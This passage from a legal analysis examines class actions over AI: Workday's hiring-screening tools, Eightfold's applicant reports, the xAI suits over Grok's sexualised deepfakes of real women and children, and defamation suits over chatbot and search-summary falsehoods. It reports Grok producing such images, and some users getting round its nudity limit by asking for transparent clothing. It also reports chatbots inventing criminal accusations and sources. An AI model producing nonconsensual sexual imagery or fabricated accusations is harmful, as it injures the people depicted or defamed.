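Three weeks later, Workday told reporters that it "rigorously" tests its products to confirm they do not harm protected groups, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Beeler had ruled that Workday did not have to disclose the tests just because it had mentioned them publicly. That may be correct under privilege law, but the public cannot give much weight to test results that Workday will not show to the people suing it. The ruling also encourages other vendors to have their lawyers run bias tests, which would keep the best evidence about a shared algorithm from the people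 it scored.

### Three tools and hundreds of employers

On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify their classes. They alleged that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, and that the AI therefore favours applicants who resemble current employees. To show how widely the software is used, they quoted a Workday witness's testimony that it handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024. The classes would therefore be huge, but these figures are not evidence of bias, because they do not compare one group's results with another's.

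Workday opposed the motion on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective as well. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes both filings. The plaintiffs are challenging three tools:

- Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting.
- Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy.
- Fetch finds past applicants whom a recruiter might want to consider.

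Workday acquired Spotlight and Fetch when it bought HiredScore in 2024. It argues that two companies built the three tools and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides which to switch on and how to configure them. Recruiters then decide whom to reject, so in Workday's view a court would have to judge job by job whether it acted as an agent.

Workday's most damaging argument may be that the plaintiffs can't show whom the tools scored. It contends there is no evidence that the tools scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people who joined the case. In sworn statements, applicants described the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the tools as from nearly 500 that had not. By those figures, fewer than one in five of the employers used any of the tools.

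This comparison weakens the applicants' personal accounts as evidence, because a rejection from a company that never switched on the AI can't show how the AI treats applicants. But the comparison does not show that the tools are fair. Most applications fail at any employer, so a tool could cut older applicants' chances by a third and they would still receive about as many rejections. Detecting the difference would require comparing the success rates of older and younger applicants at employers that used the tool.

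Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. This is the opposing side's summary, but if it is accurate, the age claim lacks two of the three things the plaintiffs have to prove. Lin had assumed in 2025 that graduation years or work history could often stand in for age. The plaintiffs can fairly complain that Workday's customers hold the missing data and that Workday resisted producing it. That may persuade Lin to allow more time or another attempt to get the records, but the plaintiffs would still need the statistics to prove their claim.

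Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members can continue only with individual suits (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

### One algorithm or hundreds of practices?

Mobley's lawyers argue that Workday's AI is the shared practice that was missing in Dukes. Lin quoted Scalia's remark about a biased test when she approved the collective. She also relied on Stockwell v. San Francisco (2014), in which police officers claimed age discrimination and the Ninth Circuit held that whether one policy had a disparate impact was the same question for the whole class.

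The argument is strongest for a tool that applies one fixed method to everybody. SafeRent's score came close to this, because it ignored every applicant's voucher, which was the alleged mistake. Candidate Skills Match may also qualify, if it extracts and compares skills the same way for every employer. Experts could then test whether it undervalues certain groups by giving it pairs of résumés that differ only in details associated with age or race.

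The argument that applicants faced a common policy is weaker if the tool learns different preferences from each employer. Suppose the software looks for applicants who resemble a company's current staff. It might favour young applicants at a technology start-up and older ones at a law firm. Workday's policy would then be to follow each employer's past hiring, which looks much like Wal-Mart's policy of letting each manager decide. The plaintiffs' best reply is that copying the existing workforce is itself a specific method with predictable results, whereas Wal-Mart's managers could each use any method they liked. An expert can also rerun the software on test applications, which nobody could do with the managers.

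Adding up results from many employers can be misleading even if they all use identical software. In the hypothetical example below, employer A recommends half of its applicants, employer B recommends a tenth, and neither treats younger and older people differently.

| | Younger applicants | Younger, recommended | Older applicants | Older, recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 800 | 400 | 200 | 100 |
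| Employer B | 200 | 20 | 800 | 80 |
| Both together | 1,000 | 420 | 1,000 | 180 |

The combined success rates of 42 and 18 percent look like severe age discrimination, but the gap exists only because more older people applied to the more selective company. Pooling can also hide real bias. Lin answered an early version of this objection by citing a case where a court accepted nationwide statistics about Costco's promotions although some regions showed no disparity, but Costco was one employer with one promotion system. For Workday's customers, a convincing analysis must compare people who sought similar jobs, which again requires the employers' data.

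Back pay is even harder to handle for a class. In 2024 there was roughly one offer for every 13 applications. If a biased score reduces a woman's chance of an offer from 8 percent to 6 percent, and the job would have paid her $10,000 more than she went on to earn, her average loss is $200 per application. To prove that she would have got the job, she would need records of the vacancy and of everyone else who applied. Courts have sometimes awarded money to a group without identifying individual victims, but the calculation would be difficult with hundreds of employers and different jobs.

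A shared algorithm can therefore supply the common question that the plaintiffs in Dukes lacked, but only if the plaintiffs show that the same tool worked in much the same way for everyone in the class. Separate classes for each tool, limited to people who applied to employers that switched it on, would have a better chance of certification than one class covering all three tools. An injunction would also be easier to win than back pay, because an order to correct Candidate Skills Match would help everyone it scores. As with SafeRent, the change to the software might be worth more to applicants than any payment.

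### Eightfold and the right to see the score

In Kistler v. Eightfold AI, filed in California in January 2026, another group of job applicants makes a claim that does not require proof of bias. They allege that Eightfold secretly compiled reports on job seekers. According to HR Dive, they accuse the company of collecting information from unverified outside sources and ranking candidates by their "likelihood of success".

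The plaintiffs rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law best known for regulating credit files. It also covers reports on a person's character or background that companies supply to employers. An employer must tell the applicant in a separate document and get her written permission before it obtains such a report. Before rejecting her because of the report, it must give her a copy and a description of her rights. The company that compiles the report must take reasonable steps to make it accurate and let her see and dispute its contents.

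A company that wilfully breaks these rules owes each person her actual losses or between $100 and $1,000, and a court can add punitive damages and legal fees. At $100 to $1,000 each, a million applicants would be owed between $100 million and $1 billion. They would not have to show that they were qualified, that the score was wrong or that they lost a job because of it. If Eightfold gave none of the applicants the required information, the same evidence about its procedures could prove that for all of them. Mobley's lawyers need outcome data from hundreds of employers, while these plaintiffs mainly need to know how Eightfold gathers its information and what it told applicants.

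The claim addresses secrecy, though, and a company could comply with the law and still produce biased scores. But secrecy can make bias harder to challenge. Experts told Reuters, in the report carried by Claims Journal, that suits over AI hiring may be rare partly because many applicants don't know that an employer used AI. An applicant who could see her score and the information behind it would at least have something to show a lawyer.

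Eightfold's position will depend largely on whether its scores count as "consumer reports". A vendor can argue that it only supplies software that employers use to analyse their own applications. The allegation about outside sources therefore matters, because a company that gathers information about people elsewhere and sells an assessment of them looks much more like a credit bureau. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, advised in 2024 that the law could cover algorithmic scores used in hiring, but it withdrew the guidance in 2025.

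The uncertainty could also prevent the class from recovering fixed damages. The Supreme Court held in Safeco v. Burr (2007) that a company does not wilfully violate this law if it follows a reasonable reading of it, even a mistaken one. Eightfold could therefore lose the argument about what its scores are and still owe only the losses each applicant can prove. An applicant who never learned she had a score would find such losses very hard to prove.

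## Sexual images made by Grok: the class suits against xAI

Around New Year 2026, the chatbot Grok produced millions of sexualised pictures, many by altering photographs of real women and children without their consent. Some of those pictured may still not know. Two groups have filed proposed class actions against Grok's developer, xAI, which Elon Musk merged into his company SpaceX in February 2026 and renamed SpaceXAI in July. The plaintiffs have plenty of shared evidence about how xAI designed and released the tool, but their injuries differ far more than those in the cases over books or scraped images of faces. No court appears to have certified a class by early December 2026.

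### How many images

Grok is built into Elon Musk's social network X, formerly Twitter. Users could tag Grok under someone's photograph and ask it to alter the picture, and Grok would post the result publicly in reply. xAI opened this feature to all X users in December 2025, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake* (2026). On 31 December Musk asked Grok to put him in a bikini, and requests to put women and girls in bikinis multiplied.

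The New York Times conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted over nine days were sexualised pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including 23,000 that appeared to show children, or one every 41 seconds (Fortune, 2026). The group's total is higher partly because it covered two more days and included men and children. Neither figure counts victims, because one person may appear in many pictures and some people, like Musk, asked for pictures of themselves.

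On 8 January xAI limited the feature on X to paying subscribers. A week later it announced that Grok would stop editing real people into revealing images in some countries, which the plaintiffs say changed nothing in the United States. They also say that requests did not slow down after 8 January, and cite an estimate of 1,500 sexualised images an hour the next day. But the estimate of three million images in eleven days works out to more than 11,000 an hour. If the two estimates are comparable, the restriction cut output by almost 90 percent, which suggests that xAI could have prevented much of the harm by acting sooner.

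### The January lawsuit

On 2 January a woman in South Carolina posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on X. The next morning she found that Grok had posted a version of it showing her in a revealing bikini. X at first refused to remove the picture, and more than a hundred people saw it in the three days before it came down. She lost about five hours' pay while she tried to get it removed and warned people that it was fake.

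She sued on 23 January as Jane Doe. Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), named here after the law firm that filed it, defines the class as everyone in the United States "depicted in sexualized or revealing deepfakes created and disseminated by Grok without their consent" within the time limit for suing. It makes eleven claims:

| Claim | What the plaintiffs allege |
|---|---|
| Design defect | Grok lacked safeguards that would have prevented the images |
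| Manufacturing defect (an alternative to the first claim) | Grok was already defective when xAI released it |
| Negligence | xAI did not take reasonable care to prevent the images |
| Public nuisance | Grok interfered with the whole public's privacy, safety and peace |
| Appropriation of likeness | xAI used people's likenesses to sell Grok |
| California's right-of-publicity statute | The same conduct, with damages of at least $750 |
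| Defamation | The images falsely implied that people had posed for them |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | xAI behaved outrageously and intended or disregarded the distress |
| Intrusion into private affairs | Creating the images was a highly offensive invasion of privacy |
| Privacy under California's constitution | xAI took away people's control over images of their bodies |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | xAI profited from an unfair and unlawful practice |

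Doe wants compensation, punitive damages and the revenue xAI earned from the practice. She also wants an injunction against further images, and an order that xAI identify its victims under the court's supervision and pay them.

The only fixed sum is $750 per person under the right-of-publicity statute, which would come to $7.5 million for 10,000 people. To get it, the plaintiffs must show that xAI used their likenesses to advertise or sell something. They argue that the free period worked as a trial and that Grok later answered requests with a link to a subscription page. xAI can reply that it was selling an image editor and that no particular woman's face helped to sell it. Whether xAI used the likenesses this way is likely to have much the same answer for everyone, so the claim suits a class action, but a single ruling could defeat it for the whole class.

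### The lawsuit over images of children

Three Tennessee teenagers filed a separate class action in March 2026. A man one of them knew had used an app to turn ordinary photographs of girls, including a yearbook picture, into child sexual abuse material and traded it online. Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) alleges that the app relied on Grok. The proposed class is everyone in the United States who is recognisable in sexualised pictures or videos that Grok made by altering real images of them as minors.

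These plaintiffs have a much stronger damages statute. Under Masha's Law, a victim of certain federal child-pornography crimes can recover her actual losses or $150,000, plus her lawyers' fees. The crimes include producing and distributing images altered to show an identifiable child. If 2,000 people qualified, they would be owed $300 million. The plaintiffs' lawyers say in one place that the $150,000 is owed per victim and in another that it is owed per violation, which raises the same problem as counting fingerprint scans in Illinois. Counting each person once seems more natural, because the $150,000 is an alternative to that person's actual losses.

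But the class definition is broader than Masha's Law, which requires sexually explicit conduct. A "sexualized" picture may not meet that requirement, so somebody would have to classify the images. The law also requires xAI to have acted knowingly. That question is common to the whole class, but it is difficult to answer if software generated the images and no employee saw them.

In July two more plaintiffs, from Wyoming and Wisconsin, joined the suit, which also added Stability AI, the maker of the Stable Diffusion image generator, as a defendant. NPR's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* reports that the new complaint alleges the app used on the Tennessee girls relied on Stability AI's tools. In March their lawyers had attributed the same images to Grok, citing the police. When an app uses several models, a victim may struggle to prove which developer's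 model produced her picture, and different images may come from different models.

### Rulings so far

By July the January suit had four plaintiffs, including a man from New Jersey. The case is before Judge P. Casey Pitts in San José, and his reported rulings have concerned procedure. On 30 July he let the plaintiffs remain anonymous because he found their fear of harm and retaliation reasonable, according to Kim (2026), in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. xAI had argued that the case involved no compelling privacy interest and that anonymity would make witness interviews harder, according to internetcases' *Nudified deepfake victims in suit against xAI can remain anonymous*. The ruling matters for the whole class because few people would volunteer to represent it if that meant attaching their real names to such images.

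On 28 September Pitts refused to pause the case or send it to Texas, where X's terms of use direct lawsuits, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. xAI had wanted the case paused during a related criminal case. In October the court chose four firms to lead the litigation, and Berger Montague says it is now interim class counsel. The appointment settles who represents the proposed class before certification, but the plaintiffs must still satisfy Rule 23 for the class to be certified.

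### One design and many injuries

The best evidence shared by the class members concerns xAI's choices. Other developers filter sexual material out of their training data, reject certain requests and scan finished images before anyone sees them. The plaintiffs allege that xAI did none of this adequately. In its published instructions, xAI told Grok that it had "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless instructed otherwise, but it prohibited sexual material involving children. Experts could test whether ordinary safeguards would have stopped the images, and the result would help decide every class member's claim.

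Class members also share the question of what xAI knew, but the answer depends on the date. On 1 January an xAI employee responded to a user's warning that Grok was putting children in bikinis, and the next day Musk joked about the trend. This evidence is more useful to someone whose picture Grok altered on 5 January than to someone whose picture it altered on 26 December. The safeguards may also have differed between Grok on X, its own app and other companies' apps that used it. Separate classes by date and product could handle these differences.

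The injuries are harder to group. Doe's picture showed her in a bikini, while a plaintiff from Ohio says that Grok posted at least six altered images of her in two days. The New Jersey plaintiff had posted a shirtless photograph of himself, so a court might have to decide how much more revealing the altered versions were. A fourth plaintiff alleges that her father used Grok to sexualise childhood photographs of her. Those pictures never appeared on X, so it is debatable whether Grok "disseminated" them by returning them to him. A woman whose image was seen only by her employer may also have suffered more than one whose image was seen by a hundred strangers.

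Defamation depends heavily on who saw the picture and where. Someone who read the request above Grok's reply would probably realise the picture was fake, but someone who received a copy might not. Claims for emotional distress would require evidence from each person. These claims resemble those from mass accidents, which the drafters of the 1966 rule considered unsuitable for a class action.

Consent is harder to handle here than in the Clearview case because Grok's users sometimes altered their own pictures. But the court could address this by limiting the class to people who had posted a photograph of themselves on X that a different account then asked Grok to sexualise. Few of them would have consented. Like Judge Alsup's limits in the Anthropic case, this would make the class manageable by leaving some people out, including everyone whose abuser used a private app.

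An issues class under Rule 23(c)(4), limited to whether Grok was defective and what xAI knew, may suit these cases better than it suits small consumer claims. Someone entitled to $150,000 and her legal fees has good reason to then prove her own injury, or to sue alone from the start. A woman who could recover only $750 would gain little from winning the shared issues unless the court could also award that sum classwide.

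An injunction would help everyone in the class without the court having to measure each person's distress, but xAI may argue that it has already changed Grok. In NPR's test in July, a free version returned an error when asked to put a woman in a bikini. State law may also force changes sooner than a class action can. Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" took effect on 1 August, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. xAI changed Grok there soon afterwards, according to eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that a federal judge has twice refused to block the law while xAI challenges it.

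### Finding victims who do not know

For pictures posted on X, xAI's records could provide a good list of victims. A single account published the pictures, each in reply to a request. If xAI still has the posts, it could use software to find the sexualised ones and trace each to the account that posted the original photograph. This method would miss people whose photographs someone else posted, such as a child in her mother's holiday pictures.

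People are harder to identify when their photographs were altered in private use of Grok. An app's logs may identify the customer who uploaded a photograph without naming the person in it. xAI could search for a matching face online, but then it would be doing what the class in the Clearview case sued over. Keeping the pictures as evidence is also a problem, because knowingly possessing sexual abuse images of children is a crime, and the March plaintiffs are suing xAI for doing so. Stability AI may have no logs, because people can download its open-weight models and run them on their own computers.

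The Wyoming plaintiff's case suggests that company records may leave out a great deal. Her stepfather allegedly used Grok to make about 7,000 images and videos from one photograph taken when she was about eleven. According to the complaint, xAI sent a single report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects such reports for the police, and included neither the images nor his internet address. In a suit against a Grok user, however, xAI claims to have made 73,604 reports in 2026 and suspended 52,222 accounts, according to Gizmodo. Even a good report leads the police to the person who made the images and may not identify the victims. Two of the Tennessee girls learned that they were victims only because investigators had searched that person's phone.

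Once the company or the police have identified somebody, notifying her could itself cause harm, because the notice might tell her that strangers have seen a fake nude picture of her. The Tennessee plaintiffs already expect to be notified for the rest of their lives whenever their images turn up in a criminal case, and their lawyers count the resulting anxiety as part of the injury. A child's notice would normally go to a parent, but in these two lawsuits one alleged abuser was a father and another a stepfather.

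Sending no notice would be worse in one respect, because a settlement could take away a victim's claim without her knowledge. The Supreme Court saw a similar danger in Amchem v. Windsor (1997), when it rejected a settlement that included people exposed to asbestos who might not have known of their exposure or might not yet have been ill. The first message could mention a privacy case about altered photographs and let the recipient choose whether to learn more. The court could also limit the release to people who file claims, though xAI would pay less for a settlement that left it open to further suits.

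### Blaming the user, and Section 230

xAI can argue that the people who typed the requests are to blame. It sued a South Carolina man in July, accusing him of turning its tool to criminal ends. The argument could also be used against class treatment. Some users made plain requests, while others got round Grok's limit on full nudity by asking for transparent clothing, so a jury might have to divide the blame differently from image to image. The plaintiffs reply that such misuse was foreseeable, especially for a product that xAI advertised as "spicy", and that better safeguards would have stopped both kinds of request.

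Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is a possible defence to the whole case. This 1996 law bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a user uploads a fake nude picture made elsewhere, X can usually rely on this protection. But the law does not protect a company that is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the material. In Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a website loses its immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful.

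xAI's best argument is that the user supplied both the photograph and the idea, and Grok merely carried out the instruction, as photo-editing software does. The plaintiffs have the better reply. The original photographs were lawful, and the unlawful part, a realistic body in a pose the person never adopted, came from Grok. On X, Grok's own account then published the result. The defence is stronger against Doe's complaint that X took three days to remove her picture, because deciding whether to remove a post is ordinary publishing. Congress also withdrew the immunity from some sex-trafficking claims in 2018, which may help the March plaintiffs, who have brought one. Whichever way a court rules, much of the reasoning would apply to the whole class.

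### The DEFIANCE Act

For AI-generated images, adults have no federal equivalent of the $150,000 available under Masha's Law. The DEFIANCE Act would let people sue over sexually explicit AI images made without their consent. The Senate passed it unanimously in January 2026, but it still needed House approval at the end of that month (Hendrix, 2026, *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*). The version the Senate passed in 2024 set damages at $150,000, or $250,000 if the image was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment.

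At $150,000 each, 10,000 women would have a claim for $1.5 billion, 200 times what they could get at $750. They would no longer have to prove how much an image had hurt them, but many of the bikini pictures might not be explicit enough to qualify. The DEFIANCE Act would also probably not cover pictures that Grok made around New Year 2026, because it would create a new liability, whereas the Illinois amendment changed only the remedy. Courts presume that laws creating a new liability do not cover past conduct unless Congress clearly provides otherwise.

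## False statements by chatbots and search summaries

Grok posted many of its altered pictures in public, where the people in them might discover them. A chatbot's false statement usually appears only on one user's screen, and the person it describes may never hear about it. A radio host, a political activist, a former FBI operative and a solar company have each sued over such statements on their own behalf. The January suit against xAI includes a defamation claim on behalf of a class, but that claim concerns pictures.

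Defamation law requires so much proof about each statement and each reader that a class would be hard to certify. TransUnion v. Ramirez, the Supreme Court's 2021 ruling on standing, adds another obstacle.

### What a defamation plaintiff has to prove

Defamation is a false statement that harms someone's reputation. The details vary by state. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware judge lists five elements (Adams, 2026): the statement was defamatory, it referred to the plaintiff, a third party received it, that person understood its damaging meaning, and it caused injury. The plaintiff also has to prove fault. A public figure must show actual malice, meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person usually has to prove only negligence.

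| What the plaintiff must prove | What a court might decide once for a class | What it would have to examine for each person |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is about her | Whether the software confuses people with similar names | Whether readers would think this answer meant her |
| It is false | Whether the software invents accusations and sources | Whether she really has a criminal record |
| Someone else read it | Whether the company's logs show who received which answers | Whether anyone but her read this answer and understood it |
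| The company was at fault | What it knew about such errors and how it tried to prevent them | Whether she is a public figure and whether she had warned the company |
| It harmed her | Very little, unless the law presumes or fixes the damages | Lost work, lost customers and distress |

Class members share the most evidence on the question of fault, because the developer chose the same safeguards for everyone. But if a model generates text describing one man as an embezzler and another as a murderer, the court still has to try two different statements.

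Plaintiffs usually can't bring a class action over a single falsehood about a large group. If a chatbot writes that the country's tattoo artists are thieves, readers learn nothing about any particular artist, so as a rule none of them has a claim. Courts make an exception for groups so small that readers will apply the accusation to each member. In 1952, after a book made sexual accusations about the staff of the Neiman-Marcus department store, a federal court in New York let the salesmen sue because there were only 25 of them, but dismissed the claims of the saleswomen, who numbered 382. The rule protects sweeping criticism of professions and police forces, which could otherwise lead to thousands of lawsuits.

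A group large enough to need a class action is usually too large for its members to sue over a statement about the group as a whole. If a model makes a separate false statement about each of 10,000 named people, the size of the group does not prevent them from suing, but a court would have to examine 10,000 statements.

### Suits against OpenAI and Google

In Walters v. OpenAI, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely said the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host who had nothing to do with the case, of embezzling from the foundation. In May 2025 a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. *Defamation in the AI Era*, a memorandum by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, sets out the court's reasons. ChatGPT had warned that it could not open the document, the journalist had his own copy,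 and he worked out within about 90 minutes that the answer was untrue. The court held that no reasonable reader in his position would have taken the answer as fact. It also found no evidence of negligence or malice, and Walters testified that he had suffered no actual damages.

The ruling rested mainly on how much one reader knew, so it did not establish that developers are never responsible for generated text. A different reader might have changed the result, which makes responsibility hard to decide for a whole class. The court's view of negligence would apply much more widely. It held that releasing a model known to make mistakes is not negligent in itself, so a class would have to identify a precaution the developer should have taken.

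Wolf River Electric, a solar company, sued Google in March 2025 over an AI Overview, the summary that appears with Google's search results. The Overview falsely stated that Minnesota's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive practices. Wolf River alleges that customers cancelled contracts, and it claims damages of between $110 million and $210 million. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court without deciding who is responsible for an Overview.

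Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over 22 statements its software produced from August to October 2025. They include invented accusations of rape, a false criminal record and a claim that he took part in the Capitol riot. In his *Complaint*, Starbuck also alleges that the software supported its accusations with nonexistent articles that it attributed to real publications.

In July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case. Google had assumed, for the purposes of its motion, that an AI model's output can be defamatory, so her decision gives little guidance on responsibility. In Delaware a complaint survives a motion to dismiss if success is merely possible, a standard that *Can AI Libel You?* (Volokh and Bambauer 2026) describes as unusually permissive. Adams also declined to consider Google's disclaimers until there was evidence of who had seen them.

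Starbuck says the false statements reached 2,843,917 users, a number he got from Google's chatbot. Google pointed out that he accuses the same chatbot of constantly making things up. Adams let him use the figure at this early stage because it might be true. The figure is probably worthless as evidence, since a chatbot does not normally have access to other people's conversations. Starbuck will need records or witnesses to prove who read the statements, and a class would need the same proof for every member.

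His stronger evidence concerns fault. He says his lawyers warned Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the statements he is suing over. Courts usually judge fault at the moment of publication, and a chatbot publishes again every time it answers, so a company that ignores a warning may be reckless about later answers. This argument helps a class less than it helps a plaintiff who complained, because most class members will not have known there was anything to complain about.

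Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over similar statements. They settled in August 2025, and Meta reportedly agreed to hire him as a consultant on political bias in its AI. Such an arrangement would be hard to offer to every member of a class of thousands.

James Keene, whose work as an FBI operative inspired the television series *Black Bird*, sued Google over AI Overviews that described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. According to Mealey's *Google* (2026), Google argued that because of its disclaimers, ordinary users would not believe the Overviews conveyed facts. In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin, of the federal court in Chicago, let part of the case proceed because the two sides disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared. As a limited public figure, Keene must prove actual malice. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that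 he alleges Google privately apologised but that its Overviews were still making false claims about him sixteen months after his first complaint.

If every user saw the same disclaimer, a court could decide its effect once for the whole class. If the disclaimer appeared only on some screens, or only after users expanded a summary, the court might have to determine what each user saw.

### The Munich injunction

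A court in Munich has gone further than the American courts in these cases by treating an Overview as Google's own statement. Two related publishers sued over a summary that appeared when people searched for a company's name with the German word for a fraud scheme. The summary accused the company of disreputable practices, such as luring customers into subscriptions. The software had confused the publishers with other companies suspected of fraud, according to *Google found responsible for AI generated search results*. On 28 May 2026 the court issued a preliminary injunction forbidding Google to repeat specified accusations, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

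According to PPC Land, the court reasoned that Google was responsible because it controls the software, which had combined material from several pages into an answer with its own structure. Some of the accusations appeared in none of the cited pages, so the publishers would have had nobody to sue if Google were not responsible. German law gives search engines some protection because people need them to navigate the web, but the court thought people could manage without AI summaries. It also rejected the argument that a label and source links were enough, because casual readers do not check an answer that looks complete.

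Google had asked for the more lenient treatment given to companies that merely pass on other people's information, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). Google disputes the Munich court's ruling (So, 2026), and a higher court could still overturn it.

The Munich approach would help a class by establishing for all members that the company is responsible for what its summaries state, but it would not reduce the other inquiries much. The injunction protects two companies from a list of particular accusations, and a court would need a different list for anyone else. In the United States, Volokh and Bambauer argue that Section 230 does not protect generated text, while Quinn Emanuel considers the question unsettled.

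### TransUnion v. Ramirez

In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car on credit in Dublin, California. The dealer refused because his name was on a "terrorist list", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021). The credit bureau TransUnion had compared customers' names with a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It marked Ramirez as a potential match because his name was similar to one on the list.

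He sued for 8,185 people with the same kind of false alert in their files. The case suited a class action in many ways, since TransUnion had used the same crude method on everyone and attached much the same warning, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act allowed fixed damages. According to Courthouse News, the jury awarded each member about $7,300, for a total of $60 million, most of it in punitive damages. An appeals court reduced the total to $40 million, or about $4,900 each.

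Pierce Atwood's *Supreme Court Addresses Concrete Harm, Limits Standing in FCRA Class Action* reports that the Supreme Court overturned the award by five votes to four. TransUnion had sent the reports of 1,853 class members to businesses during the period covered by the evidence. Those people had standing because the injury from sending a business a misleading terrorist alert about someone closely resembles the injury in defamation. TransUnion argued that "potential match" was not literally false, but the Court considered the harm from a misleading label close enough to the harm from a false one.

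The other 6,332 class members could not recover damages for their alerts because they had not shown that anyone outside the company received them. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared an unsent alert to a defamatory letter left in its writer's desk drawer, according to Troutman's *Supreme Court Decision* (2021). The class had also complained about the format of letters TransUnion sent to its members. Only Ramirez could sue over the format, because nobody else had shown that they opened the letters, SCOTUSblog reports.

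Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by the three liberal justices. He argued that people had historically been able to sue in federal court over violations of their personal rights without proving any further harm. Congress had created such a right here, and he thought the Court should not override it. Paul Weiss' *Supreme Court Limits Standing for Statutory Claims* explains that Justice Elena Kagan, in a separate dissent, would still have required a concrete injury but would generally have deferred to Congress about what counts as one. She would also have counted a risk of harm, according to the ABA Journal's *Thomas, liberal justices dissent in SCOTUS standing decision*. Because TransUnion's business was selling credit reports, she did not find it far-fetched that it would sell more of them.

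Three years later, another federal appeals court made the rule stricter. Marco Fernandez had applied for a flat in Maryland after returning from a Navy deployment. A report from the screening company RentGrow listed him as a possible match for a man linked to a drug-trafficking organisation. The manager who received it did not know what the abbreviation for the Treasury list meant, and nothing suggested that anyone had read the details at the end of the report. The court held in *Fernandez v. RentGrow, Inc* (Rushing, 2024) that Fernandez had to show that someone had read and understood the accusation, or had otherwise taken it into account, and not just that the report was sent. It threw out the class certification and told the trial judge to reconsider.

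### A model that would defame 10,000 people if asked

Suppose a chatbot confuses 10,000 private people with convicted fraudsters, but makes the mistake in one out of ten answers about each person. If five strangers ask about each person and the answers are independent, the chance that at least one stranger receives the false accusation is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. On average, the chatbot would defame about 4,100 of the 10,000 people. It would defame about 1,000 if one stranger asked about each person, and about 8,800 if twenty did.

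Under *TransUnion*, the 5,900 could not recover damages in federal court. Their position is even weaker than that of the 6,332 people with unsent alerts, because TransUnion had at least recorded the accusation in a file, whereas a chatbot may not produce the sentence until someone asks. A person who looks herself up and sees the accusation has not shown that anyone else read it. She can ask her lawyer to run the same search to show what the model does, but courts usually will not let a plaintiff sue over a publication she arranged herself.

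The 4,100 class members who were defamed have standing only if they can prove that they were among those defamed. A 41 percent chance of having been defamed is not enough. The company's logs could provide the proof, if the company still has them and a court orders it to search them. Such a search would also expose what millions of users had privately asked about other people. To limit that exposure, the court could keep the logs secret and have an independent expert search them for answers that accused a class member of fraud by name.

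The Fernandez ruling may be less of an obstacle here. People who ask a chatbot about someone usually read its answer, and everyone understands the word "fraudster". It is harder to presume that users read a search summary, since they may scroll past it. Rushing also accepted that a false alert could injure someone if it influenced an assessment that the landlord relied on. If an employer's AI agent reads the accusation and rejects the applicant, she could argue that she suffered a real injury even though no human read the accusation.

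Even with perfect logs, the two sides could argue about what each reader knew, as they did in Walters. A mistaken-identity class would work best if the software attached the same accusation to people for the same reason and always displayed it in the same way. Such output would resemble TransUnion's alerts much more than a conversation with a chatbot.

### A class limited to negligent design

Plaintiffs could seek an issues class, asking the court to decide only whether the developer designed its product carelessly. They might claim, for example, that an AI summary should not accuse a named person of a crime unless a cited page supports the accusation. Experts could test how often the software broke this rule and estimate what it would have cost to add a check.

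Class members would still need standing, and as with other issues classes, only those with substantial losses, such as a businessman who lost a contract, would probably go on to claim damages. A single adverse ruling on safeguards, like the one against Walters, could also end the claim for everyone in the class.

The free-speech objection is that plaintiffs would be using negligence claims to avoid the limits on defamation claims. The Supreme Court stopped a similar attempt in Hustler Magazine v. Falwell (1988), when it required a public figure suing for emotional distress to prove actual malice. The class would therefore probably have to exclude public figures. A broad duty of care could also lead developers to block all answers about crime or misconduct, including true ones about powerful people. A duty to check citations is easier to defend because it would mostly remove accusations that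 the software's own sources do not support. The Munich publishers and Keene both complained of accusations that did not appear in the cited pages.

### A class that asks only for corrections

Another possible class would seek a court order instead of money. The order would require the company to create a system for correcting false statements. A person could submit proof of an error, and the company would have to investigate by a deadline and check that the model did not repeat the error in other words. A Rule 23(b)(2) class might fit because one system could serve every class member.

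Under TransUnion, a substantial and imminent risk of future harm can support an injunction but not damages. The plaintiffs would have to show that someone is likely to ask about them soon and receive the false answer. A politician could show this more easily than a private person whom few people look up.

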